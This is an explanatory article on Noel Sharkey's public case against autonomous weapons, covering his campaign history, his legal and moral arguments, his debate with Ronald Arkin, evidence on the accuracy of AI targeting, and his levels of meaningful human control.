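# Noel Sharkey's public case against autonomous weapons

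## Who is Noel Sharkey, and where has he argued against autonomous weapons?

Noel Sharkey is a computer scientist from Belfast, emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, and a founder of the international movement against what campaigners call killer robots. He wants a treaty banning weapons that kill without a human making the decision. He has pressed for international rules since August 2007 in newspapers, lectures, UN meetings and Parliament.

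Sharkey's academic work was in machine learning and in cognitive science, the study of how minds process information. Most people in Britain know him as the head judge of *Robot Wars*, a BBC television contest in which home-built machines fought each other in an arena. In the BBC's *The legacy of TV's Robot Wars*, he recalled that he joined reluctantly, fearing for his reputation as a professor, and stayed because the children at his talks had begun to ask about gearing and torque. According to ICRAC's profile page, *Noel Sharkey*, he also held a Senior Media Fellowship from a British research council between 2004 and 2010. He was already a practised broadcaster when he turned to the subject of weapons, and that experience shows in how he made his case.

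For most of the years since, he spoke as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars with no connection to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). ICRAC now lists Peter Asaro of the New School in New York as chair and Sharkey as emeritus chair. The handover seems to have come after June 2023, when Sharkey introduced himself as chairman to a House of Lords committee.

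### The weapons, the law and the forum

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sharkey gave the Lords much the same definition, which he credited to the United States (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He is concerned with who or what performs the "critical functions" of selecting a target and applying force to it. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon on this definition if a person still chooses what it fires at.

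With a remotely piloted drone such as the Predator, a person at a distant console watches the camera picture, picks the target and fires. With an autonomous weapon, software picks the target, though the two could look identical from outside. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* describes computer-controlled tanks, planes, ships and submarines, and rejects the picture of a humanoid robot from the *Terminator* films.

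International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of war, set out in the Geneva Conventions and their later additions, especially Additional Protocol I of 1977. Three of its duties recur in Sharkey's case. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so some attacks that kill civilians are lawful. Precaution requires attackers to take care to spare civilians, for instance by rechecking the target or calling off a strike when a bus pulls up beside it.

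The treaty talks have mostly taken place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework agreement whose separate protocols ban or restrict particular kinds of weapon. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a result. Campaigners nonetheless saw promise in it. Human Rights Watch (2014) noted that its members include all five permanent members of the Security Council, Israel and South Korea, and that a CCW protocol had already banned blinding lasers pre-emptively. In November 2013 the members agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons the following year, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work. The broad membership also makes agreement difficult. The United States, Russia and Israel were still resisting binding rules when Foulkes reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) on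 that November's session.

### From a newspaper article to a campaign, 2007 to 2013

Sharkey's early interest in robot ethics concerned issues such as leaving children in the care of machines. He later told journalists that he became aware of military plans in early 2007 and spent six months reading US Air Force documents. That August he published an article in the *Guardian*. According to the extract in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), he wrote that the first armed ground robots had arrived in Iraq, that fully autonomous ones were high on the American military agenda, and that armies were about to hand life-and-death decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He called for international legislation and a code of ethics. Soldiers operated the robots in Iraq remotely and decided when to fire, but Sharkey was alarmed by what such robots would lead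 to.

Sharkey's demands were looser at this stage than they later became. In *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), he asked for legislation on "how, where and when" armies could use autonomous robots. In an interview from about the same time, Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, he proposed a global ban that would last until such weapons could comply with the rules protecting noncombatants.

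Early in 2008, Sharkey took his argument to a military audience in a keynote address to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. He warned of a robot arms race and of terrorists building autonomous weapons from hobby parts, for as little as £250 apiece by his estimate, according to Times Higher Education's *University of Sheffield* (2008). The Register's *AI prof* (2008) mocked the speech, announcing that the robot terrorists were coming ("Aiee!") and filing it under "robopocalypse". Dennis Gormley, a missile specialist, gave a more serious reply, telling Scientific American that turning a kit aeroplane into a drone bomber would take years of difficult work and was beyond any terrorist group. But Gormley had a somewhat different weapon in mind, an aircraft that could carry up to several hundred pounds of explosive and would have cost more than £250.

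The August 2009 press briefing, also in London, was a deliberate attempt to get media coverage. Sharkey believes that academics have a duty to alert the public to ethical problems in their field, and Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reports that he sought media attention because unmanned vehicles were being used to kill and no longer just to watch. The US Air Force had just published a long-range plan in which aircraft would make combat decisions while people monitored them. Sharkey responded that the military had taken its idea of AI from science fiction. He feared "dumb" machines with permission to kill, and he thought machines were at least 50 years from being able to tell friend from foe, according to Hartley, in *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*.

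He also told that audience that he was neither a pacifist nor an anti-war campaigner. Hartley printed Sharkey's warning beside a count of 60 drone attacks in Pakistan that had killed 14 members of al-Qaeda and 687 civilians. Hartley names no source for the count, and people had chosen the targets of those strikes. The count supports an argument about remote killing and poor intelligence, but it does not show whether software would do worse. Reports of Sharkey's talks often cover remote killing and autonomous weapons together.

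ICRAC was founded in September 2009. According to its summary of a *New Scientist* report, the four founders were Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, who between them covered robotics, physics, bioethics and philosophy. In its mission statement, ICRAC called for discussion of limits on the range and armament of remotely operated systems, a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and a prohibition on robot weapons in space. It also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons because machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The statement did not include the earlier proviso about waiting until the technology complies with the law. Either Sharkey's position had hardened in about a year, or the magazine's paraphrase had made his earlier position sound more conditional than it was.

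Four scholars could do little lobbying alone, and larger organisations turned the idea into a campaign. According to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, about 65 campaigners from 30 non-governmental organisations met in London on 22 April 2013 to plan the work, and the next day the coalition presented itself to the press and placed a talking "friendly" robot in Parliament Square. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, listed Sharkey as a speaker in its *Media Advisory* (2013), with the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. The coalition now demanded a treaty pre-emptively banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, as stated in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013).

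The campaigners agreed less about how soon the weapons would come. Article 36's notice said that armies could deploy them in the next 20 years. According to ICRAC, Sharkey had told the *Observer* in February that they would be available within the decade.

### A public lecture: Northeastern University, November 2013

In November 2013 Sharkey travelled to Geneva to urge the CCW to take up a ban, and on 22 November he spoke for two hours at Northeastern University in Boston. The lecture is a fair example of how he addresses a general audience. It opened a day on drones and killer robots, in a series on controversial issues in security studies. The university's account, *The humanitarian case against killer robots* (2013), outlines what he said.

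Sharkey first argued that autonomous weapons could breach the legal principles of distinction and proportionality. He said that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage takes a great deal of human thought, so robots must not do it "under any circumstance". He also made much blunter appeals, asking, "Who in his right mind would automate the decision to kill?" He then turned to the CIA's drone strikes in countries the United States was not at war with, and said that he did not like seeing children killed.

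More than a dozen students asked questions. One asked what students could do, and Sharkey suggested a youth movement. Another asked a harder question, whether automating war would reduce the number of people who die in it. Sharkey replied that he had nothing against protecting soldiers, but that killer robots might lead a country into more battles than it wanted, and that if they increased terrorism it was unclear whom they protected. His answer is reasonable, but it addresses the number of battles rather than the deaths in each one, so a given battle might still be less bloody. He may have said more in the two hours than the short report records.

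The setting was friendly to Sharkey but included people from outside his circle. The organiser, Denise Garcia, was also a member of ICRAC, and the afternoon panel, which Sharkey moderated, included a political scientist from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Stephen Flynn, who directed a research centre at Northeastern, opened the event by saying that such issues "don't lend themselves to slogans or bumper stickers", although the campaign Sharkey was there to represent had a slogan as its name.

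### Scientists, diplomats and peers, 2014 to 2023

On 13 May 2014 Sharkey debated the American roboticist Ronald Arkin at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. They appeared together again in June at the Euroscience Open Forum, a public science conference in Copenhagen. RTÉ's *Fears over robots in warfare* reports that Sharkey named the United States, China, Israel, Taiwan and Russia there as developers of the weapons. He argued that a ban had to come before the first use, because one country's use would make it easier for the rest to follow. Arkin wanted research into whether more selective robots could save civilian lives. In 2015 Sharkey lectured at a festival in Reykjavik organised by the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM). The lecture, whose title included the question "What Can We Do?" according to IIIM's *Killer Robots Coming Soon*, covered the autonomous weapons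 that armies already had and the ethical questions they raised.

His manner at the UN is different. On 10 and 11 April 2018 he delivered two statements to the GGE for ICRAC, which also submitted his working paper on human control of weapons. In the published openings of the statements, he addresses the chair, praises the morning's discussion and introduces a correction as "a pedantic note". The working paper starts from the engineering literature on how people supervise machines. These passages don't mention sleepwalkers or dead children, and they address the narrower question of what a human operator must be able to do, rather than whether machines should kill.

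That August, just before the next Geneva session, Sharkey gave an interview to Verdict, a technology news site. He called the definition of an autonomous weapon "quite simple really" and blamed most of the arguing over it on people who wanted to slow the talks down. He briefly gave three reasons for a ban: human dignity, the inability of machines to tell civilians from soldiers in the fog of war, and proportionality. He said that soldiers have refused to fire on crowds during revolutions, but robots would do what they were programmed to do. He added that he did not oppose autonomous machines in general and would happily see billions spent on robots for bomb disposal.

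In Dublin on 2 April 2019, Sharkey told a public audience that it was his job to make them miserable. According to UCD's *Are robots out to get us?* (2019), much of the talk concerned bias in civilian software. He showed a video of a soap dispenser that ignored a Black man's hand, and said that 95% of the people British police had picked out of crowds with face recognition were innocent. He then turned to weapons. This order suits lay listeners, who can judge a soap dispenser for themselves and may then wonder about the same kind of sensor on a gun.

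On 8 June 2023, Sharkey gave evidence by video link to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies the subject at the University of Buckingham. He was much more guarded than in his newspaper writing. He offered a definition, cited manufacturers' small print and the Geneva Conventions, and admitted what he did not know. He said he believed reports that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had been tested autonomously in Syria, but had "no real evidence for this as yet". He also told stories, and twice cut himself short for lack of time. When he described British diplomats huddling in a corner with the Americans at the UN, one peer suggested that he had damaged relations between the two countries. He called the campaign's ten years at the UN "very depressing".

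A limited search for talks and interviews from 2024 to 2026 found none later than this session. Asaro delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) to UN delegates in New York on 13 May 2025.

Some sources record Sharkey's exact words more reliably than others. Press reports condense what was said, and some contain mistakes. RTÉ, for example, described ICRAC as a coalition of human rights organisations, apparently confusing it with the campaign. Even the Lords transcript may contain errors, and anyone who quotes it publicly must point out that neither the peers nor the witnesses have had a chance to correct them.

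| Date | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | *Guardian* article | His own text; extract at The Kurzweil Library |
| Early 2008 | Royal United Services Institute keynote | Press reports, among them Times Higher Education |
| August 2009 | London press briefing | Press reports by Times Higher Education and Hartley |
| April 2013 | Campaign launch, London | Statement and account by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
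| November 2013 | Northeastern University lecture | The host university's report, with quotations |
| May 2014 | UN debate with Arkin | No video that Robohub's *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* (2014) could trace; a podcast sets out both positions |
| June 2014 | Euroscience Open Forum, Copenhagen | Press report by RTÉ |
| 2015 | Reykjavik lecture | Video from IIIM |
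| April 2018 | Two statements to the GGE | Delivered texts from ICRAC |
| August 2018 | Interview before a Geneva session | Video and article by Verdict |
| April 2019 | Dublin lecture | The host's report, from UCD |
| June 2023 | House of Lords evidence | Official transcript |

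## Why does Sharkey say machines should not decide whom to kill?

Sharkey makes a legal argument and a moral one. The legal argument is that nobody can guarantee that an autonomous weapon will obey the laws of war. The moral argument is that a machine should not decide to kill even if it would choose correctly. He usually presents them together, along with a warning about global security, but they need to be judged separately because improvements in AI could make the legal argument fail but would not affect the moral one.

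### The argument from the laws of war

Sharkey set out the legal argument for the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023. Lord Clement-Jones suggested to him that AI is only applied statistics. Sharkey accepted this and built his case on it. Machine learning, he said, is statistical pattern recognition. Engineers show a program a huge number of examples, and the program adjusts its internal settings until it sorts them correctly. They then test it on examples it has not seen, which shows that it can handle new cases of a familiar kind. A chess program, for instance, trains on many games and then plays new ones that still follow the rules of chess.

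Unfamiliar situations keep arising on a battlefield. Enemies use tricks and decoys, and Sharkey said that the number of possible events may be infinite. An army cannot let the program learn in combat, because learning may take millions of attempts and people would die meanwhile. Good test results therefore do not show that the program will handle the next unfamiliar situation, and he concluded that nobody can guarantee compliance with the principles of distinction, proportionality or precaution. The reasoning is sound, but it applies to any program that learns from examples, including one that drives a car.

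Sharkey's earlier article *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) explains what a weapon would need to comply with the principle of distinction. It would need sensors that reveal more than the presence of a human being, and common sense about the situation. It would also need a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, but Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The Israeli Harpy, which dives onto radar transmitters, cannot detect whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft battery or the roof of a school.

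Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least damage, and the US military already had software for that, called bugsplat. He wrote that in an attack near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the deaths to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which he thought only an experienced commander could do.

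Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, disagreed. In a paper for a Red Cross expert meeting, published in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he argued that the law requires an objective assessment of facts and that states could agree on a formula for proportionality. He also thought lawful conduct was easier to expect from a programmer in a peaceful office than from a soldier under fire. But he conceded that military advantage changes constantly with the commander's plans, and he advised limiting the weapons for the time being to situations that require no proportionality assessment. He assumed that people could always predict what the weapon would do, which Sharkey denies.

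### The coffin in the alleyway

Sharkey gave the Lords an example from Afghanistan. US marines had caught a group of insurgents in an alleyway and were about to shoot when they noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. The marines bared and bowed their heads and let the procession pass. Sharkey said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed all the men.

A rule against shooting people who carry coffins would not fix this, because the insurgents would soon notice that coffin-bearers survive and, as Sharkey said, all of them would carry coffins. If the engineers removed the rule, the weapon would kill mourners again. If they made an exception for anyone with a visible rifle, the insurgents would hide their rifles in the coffin. Each repair would last only until the enemy worked it out, and every copy of the weapon would have the same weakness. Soldiers fall for false coffins too, but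 a marine who has heard of the trick can shout to the bearers or watch how they walk, without waiting for a software update. Paddy Walker, who gave evidence beside Sharkey, made a similar point about tanks, saying he would paint his turret pink if the software was designed to recognise a grey one.

The story is weaker evidence about the law than it sounds. Fighters who have not surrendered generally remain lawful targets, even at a funeral, so the marines could probably have fired without committing a crime. They showed mercy, so the story fits Sharkey's moral argument better than his legal one. He also gave the Lords no date or source for it. His prediction is now dated, because general-purpose AI models can recognise a funeral in a photograph. A weapon that carried one might well notice the coffin, though it would still have to cope with new tricks by the enemy.

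### Why testing matters so much

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Reviewers can measure a bomb's properties, such as the energy it releases. Sharkey supports these reviews but told the Lords that they are almost impossible for an autonomous weapon. Simulations and laboratory trials do not show how it will behave in battle, particularly when it meets other military systems. He said there was "no formal way" of testing one and none on the horizon. Reviewers cannot certify that a weapon will behave lawfully if they cannot predict what it will do.

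The ICRC had also reported in 2014 that it was unclear how anyone could test such weapons adequately, because no standard methods existed for autonomous systems. Few states carry out reviews of any kind. Sharkey estimated that about 12 were capable of doing so, and Lord Browne, a committee member, counted eight that appeared to do so out of 174 parties to the protocol.

The argument is much stronger for some uses than for others. Some participants at the Red Cross meeting thought a weapon could comply with the law if it performed a simple task in a predictable place, as some existing systems do. Others replied that it would be hard to make armies keep to those limits. A reviewer might reasonably approve a system that shoots down missiles over open sea but have no basis for approving one that hunts for fighters in a town.

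### The face-recognition figures

In his 2019 Dublin lecture, Sharkey used face recognition as an example of software that works badly outside the laboratory. According to UCD, he said it achieved 98% recognition in the lab for a clean-shaven white man, but did worse for women and for people with darker skin. When police used it on crowds, "the best they did was 5% accuracy", and at the Notting Hill Carnival accuracy was 2%.

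Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, obtained the police figures through freedom-of-information requests. Its *"Dangerous and inaccurate" police facial recognition exposed* (2018) reported that 98% of the Metropolitan Police's matches and 91% of South Wales Police's were wrong. IAPP's *Investigation finds high level of inaccuracy from police use of facial recognition* gives the Welsh count as 2,451 false matches out of 2,685. *Flaws in recognition technology could 'change face of policing'* (Hudson, 2018) gives an average error rate of 95%. So 5% correct was the average, not the best result, which was nearly 9%. Either Sharkey misspoke or the university's report misreported what he said.

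The contrast between 98% and 5% is also misleading because the figures measure different things. The 98% concerns how often the software recognises a face, while the 5% is the share of its alerts that were right, which depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. If 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist, software that spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will raise about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. About 92% of its alerts are then wrong, even though it correctly clears 99.9% of the innocent people.

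Live facial recognition systems now perform far better. False alerts fell from 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces. In the first four deployments listed in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts, none of them recorded as false. Sharkey's worry about race may still apply even if his worry about accuracy no longer does. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight in ten false alerts involved black people, though the force says the sample is too small to be significant.

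Sharkey's figures therefore no longer describe the technology. In 2012 he expected machines to gain, at most, limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but they could find known faces in a street far sooner than that. A police camera, however, compares a face with photographs of particular people, whereas a weapon would have to determine whether a stranger is a fighter. Richard Moyes of the group Article 36 told the Lords that this depends on context, and that even carrying a gun does not automatically make someone a lawful target.

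Rare targets are also a problem because a very accurate weapon could still kill mostly civilians in a town with few fighters. In a 2026 trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got only one alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That alert was false, even though an error rate of one in 330,000 is excellent.

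### The moral argument

In August 2018 Sharkey addressed the governmental experts in Geneva again, in a statement that ICRAC (2018) published as delivered. After repeating that nobody can guarantee compliance with the law, he turned to morality. He said that no machine can recognise a human being as a human being, meaning that it cannot respect a person's rights and dignity, or understand what it means to be at war or to end a life. He was not denying that software can label a shape in an image as a person.

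Sharkey argued that the "calculated results" of a program are not human decisions, even though people write the program. He said that someone must be accountable for the deaths afterwards, but that moral responsibility also requires a person to recognise the human target and to reflect on the value of life and on whether violence is justified.

An artillery shell cannot recognise people either, and neither could the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines in 1943. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the Fido as an early example of a weapon that finds its own target. If a weapon is immoral because it cannot recognise people, then every weapon is immoral. Sharkey's best answer is that the gunner does the recognising, since the gunner chooses where the shell will land and can think about who is there. A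 person switches on an autonomous weapon, but the software picks the target.

The difference is one of degree. A gunner who shells a distant village may know nothing about the people in it, while a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against tanks in an empty desert may know quite well whom it will kill. In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow, a co-founder of ICRAC, describes a spectrum of autonomy that starts with the landmine. According to Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, the US delegation went further at the UN in May 2014 and said that weapons do not make decisions at all, because people set the criteria and machines match what they sense against them.

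This puts Sharkey in an awkward position, because he has mocked people who describe robots as if they were soldiers. When a Pentagon official praised robots for never being hungry or afraid, Sharkey replied that the same was true of a landmine and of his washing machine. That comparison makes it harder for him to object to delegating decisions to robots, since nobody can delegate a decision to a washing machine.

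Sharkey's argument is stronger if it does not assume that the machine decides anything. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the wrong is that no human being has judged that this person, here and now, should die. By this reasoning, antipersonnel mines and blind shelling are also wrong, which Sharkey could accept. The argument leaves open how specific the human judgement has to be, and better sensors cannot settle that. The view has gained support from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in July 2026 called the weapons "morally repugnant" and said that decisions over life and death must stay with humans, according to Hale (2026), in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*.

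### Ronald Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who debated Sharkey at the UN in May 2014, thinks Sharkey has the humanitarian argument backwards. Wareham's report, which the campaign for a ban published, summarises the debate. Arkin had already made his case in a paper for the Red Cross meeting that March.

Arkin starts from how soldiers behave, and at the UN he called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". War crimes have continued through some 150 years of humanitarian law, and he blames revenge, bad training, unclear orders, contempt for the enemy and sometimes pleasure in killing. His 2014 slides for the NDIA, an American defence industry association, cite a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. In it, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly. Only 47% of soldiers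 and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

Arkin thinks a robot could do better than a human soldier. It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It feels no panic or anger. It could carry sensors that see through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin links that failing to the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence alone might restrain them. If such machines came to obey the law better than soldiers do, fewer civilians would die, and armies might have a moral duty to use them.

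He said robots would reach that standard "not soon and not easily", and then only in narrow situations and alongside soldiers. His own laboratory had taken "baby-steps" and tested a prototype in simulation. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was not clear whether anyone could achieve the goal. He supported a moratorium and did not rule out a ban in principle, but thought a ban at that point was premature and probably unenforceable. Neither man wanted armies to deploy these weapons in 2014, but they disagreed about whether to prohibit them before the research was complete.

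At the debate Sharkey called Arkin's hopes a "dream". He said there was no reliable method of telling civilians from fighters and no way to quantify the balance between civilian lives and military advantage. He also doubted that the weapons would stay in the hands of one careful state. After the chair opened the floor, the Nobel laureate Jody Williams asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever built a weapon to reduce civilian casualties.

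Sharkey had already criticized Arkin's design in 2012. Its "guilt" was a single number that rose whenever someone reported a violation, and the weapon stopped firing when the number passed a set level. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat turning off the heating. The software also relied on other systems to identify civilians, and nobody had yet built them. Sharkey called such promises "hopeware" and wanted to spend the money on training soldiers better. His criticism of the vocabulary is fair, but his own comparison helps Arkin. In Sharkey's example, a care-home owner has been letting elderly residents freeze to save money, and the law forces him to install a thermostat. The residents are then warmer, even though the thermostat has no morals.

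Sharkey wants a guarantee that the weapon will comply with the law, while Arkin wants it to comply better than people do. Sharkey's demand is too strict as a legal standard. No army can guarantee the conduct of its soldiers, and the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, not to be infallible. But the testing problem also applies to Arkin's standard. To show that a robot behaves better than soldiers, someone has to measure it in the confused and hostile conditions in which soldiers fail. If trial results do not carry over to those conditions, nobody can know that the robot is better until it has fought.

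### How well does military AI identify targets?

In published figures, human analysts were still more accurate than the US military's Maven Smart System. Maven searches video and other data for possible targets and marks them with a yellow box for a human operator, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions. According to the Brennan Center, the objects were tanks and the bad conditions were snow. Maven's training data leaned towards deserts, and *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* notes that the system did worse elsewhere.

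Sharkey described this failure to the Lords, and here weather alone caused it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a worse result from an earlier US Air Force experiment, in which the software was right 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, because its developers had fed it the wrong training data. Newer software has very probably improved on both results, as the police cameras did. But a weapon that does not detect a change in conditions cannot hold its fire when unsure, and Arkin's case depends on it doing so.

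More recent evidence comes from Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. That figure doesn't measure how often the software hits civilians. Still, his company and every other Ukrainian maker that spoke to the reporter leave the final strike to an operator, and he gave the safety of civilians as the reason. He said autonomy works well in large offensives against targets in the open. Sharkey wrote in 2014 that automatic recognition worked only on military objects in uncluttered places, such as tanks in a desert. The technology has improved since then. According to Fleming, Ukrainian drones used machine learning to select and strike targets deep inside Russia in June 2025. But clutter and concealment still often defeat automatic targeting.

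A US strike in 2026 supported Arkin's low opinion of human performance. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. Later reviews did not correct the entry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) concluded that the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have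 revealed the school.

It is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Minab is a good reason to have software check human analysts' work, but not to let software attack by itself, because an autonomous weapon that took its targets from the same database would have hit the same school.

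## What would human control require, and which weapons would he ban?

Sharkey wants a person to make the decision to kill, so he has to say what counts as deciding. A soldier who presses a button whenever a screen lights up takes part in the attack without deciding much. Sharkey gave his fullest answer in Geneva in April 2018, in a working paper and two short statements to the Group of Governmental Experts.

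### Defining the weapon

On 10 April he asked delegates to keep artificial intelligence out of the definition of autonomous weapons, warning against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI" (ICRAC 2018). A weapon is autonomous if people have handed the critical functions to a machine, whatever computing methods the machine uses. By this test, a drone that homes in on radar signals with very simple software is an autonomous weapon, but a planning system built on the most advanced language model is not if a person picks the targets.

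The British government was then using a much more demanding definition, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that, so a government could promise never to own autonomous weapons and still buy weapons that chose their own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in their 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, that a House of Lords committee called this definition "out of step" with the rest of the world's.

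Sharkey took his definition from the Red Cross, which deliberately made it broad enough to include some existing weapons so that states could examine what makes those weapons acceptable (ICRC 2016). The definition therefore cannot determine which weapons to ban, though Sharkey has sometimes written as if it could. In his 2014 paper for the Red Cross meeting, he said that no army had yet fielded an autonomous weapon, and in a footnote he described the anti-missile guns already in service as "not fully autonomous". But those guns select and shoot at targets by themselves, so they meet the definition he endorsed in 2018, and he needs another reason to exempt them from a ban.

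### What the operator must be able to do

On 11 April Sharkey opened with what he called a "pedantic note": nobody can have meaningful human control of an autonomous weapon, because a weapon under such control is no longer autonomous. He then dismissed the usual labels for human control. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop" can stop one. The "broader loop", an approach the Dutch government favoured, counts commanders' planning before launch as human control. None of these labels specifies how much the person can see or how long they have to think.

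The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to address this problem. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) argued that pressing a "fire" button when prompted by a computer, without understanding the situation, is not substantive control.

In a statement published by ICRAC (2018), Sharkey divided human control into control by use and control by design. Control by use covers what the operator must do during an attack, which the law on targeting governs. Control by design requires engineers to make weapons that cannot operate without meaningful human control. A drone that normally waits for approval but attacks on its own if it loses its radio link would fail on design, even if its operator were conscientious. Sharkey argued that a weapon nobody can sufficiently control is already illegal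 under the law on weapons.

He then set three conditions for every attack:

1. The commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and can react to anything that has changed since the planning.
2. The person thinks actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm.
3. The person has a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

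It is not clear how strictly Sharkey meant these conditions to apply. In the statement he said that states should "ideally" follow them, but in the working paper, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he listed nearly the same conditions as "necessary". The difference matters greatly for weapons that armies already use.

### Why approval may not be enough

The working paper starts with the psychology of reasoning, which can be fast and automatic, as when riding a bicycle, or slow and deliberate. Deliberate reasoning needs attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Sharkey drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to identify four weaknesses of automatic reasoning: people overlook ambiguity, invent causes and intentions, believe what they are told, and ignore missing evidence. They may see farm workers loading muckrakes onto a truck and mistake the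 rakes for rifles. Or they may judge a man firing a gun to be hostile without looking around and noticing the wolf that is after his goats.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence. Sharkey used it to rank five levels of supervisory control, which he adapted from research on how people oversee machines. He judged Level 3 more harshly in his 2018 paper than in his 2014 paper, which the ICRC published. Amoroso and Tamburrini later adopted the levels with small changes but allowed exceptions.

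| Level | Who does what | Sharkey, 2014 | Sharkey, 2018 | Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before any attack | Acceptable | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable | Could be acceptable, with real deliberation | Normal rule |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Could be acceptable, with enough time | Unacceptable | For targets known in advance, or places confirmed free of civilians |
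| 4 | A program selects a target and a person can veto, in limited time on Sharkey's version | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Possibly, for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Never |

An invented attack shows how the levels differ. A lieutenant is watching drone video of a farming district from which the enemy has been firing rockets. Men are loading long metal tubes onto a lorry. The tubes are irrigation pipes, and a half-dug trench lies just outside the picture.

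At Level 1, nobody has told her that the tubes are rockets. She zooms out, sees the trench, and watches until the men start laying pipe.

At Level 2 a program gives her six possible targets, with the lorry at the top. While choosing which one to attack, she may forget to ask whether any of them is legitimate. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) reports that Sharkey warned a Geneva audience that people assume one of the options must be right. She might check and reject all six if she had half an hour, but with two minutes she will probably choose the first.

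At Level 3, the program shows the operator only the lorry and waits for her approval. To refuse, she needs a reason to distrust software that may have been right all week. She sees the tubes as rockets because the computer has called them that.

At Level 4, the weapon will fire in fifteen seconds unless the operator stops it. If she is unsure and does nothing, the men it has targeted die. The law requires the opposite, since an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. At Level 5, the operator switched the weapon on that morning and her attention is now elsewhere.

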